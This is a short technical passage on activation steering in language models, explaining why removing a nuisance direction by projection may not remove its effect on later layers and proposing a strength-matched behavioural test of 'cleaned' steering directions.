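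A direction perpendicular to a nuisance vector can still affect the nuisance feature, because later layers may not detect the feature along that vector. Suppose a later layer measures the topic by adding 0.3 times an activation's first number to its second. Steering with the cleaned direction (2, 0) raises this measurement by 0.6, even though (2, 0) is perpendicular to the topic vector (0, 5). In the earlier terms, projection removes the pattern that the topic adds to activations, but later layers detect the topic with filters that may differ from that pattern.

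Those responses need not be linear either. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that classifiers with curved boundaries can often recover a feature after a linear method has hidden it from every linear classifier. A language model's feed-forward networks are nonlinear, so they could recover it too. Later layers may also recreate a component that researchers have removed.

Very different vectors can steer a behaviour equally well. Xing and colleagues computed vectors for the same emotions from text and from images, and in the models they studied, the two vectors for an emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. When they added either kind of vector while a model looked at photographs of faces, the model became more likely to name the intended emotion and less likely to name others, by similar amounts. Cleaning could therefore change a direction a great deal without changing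 the model's answers.

One way to test cleaning behaviourally is to steer with the raw and cleaned directions, adjust their strengths until the concept is equally strong in both sets of answers, and compare how often the nuisance feature appears. Without matching the strengths, a cleaned direction could seem to have fewer side effects only because it steers more weakly.
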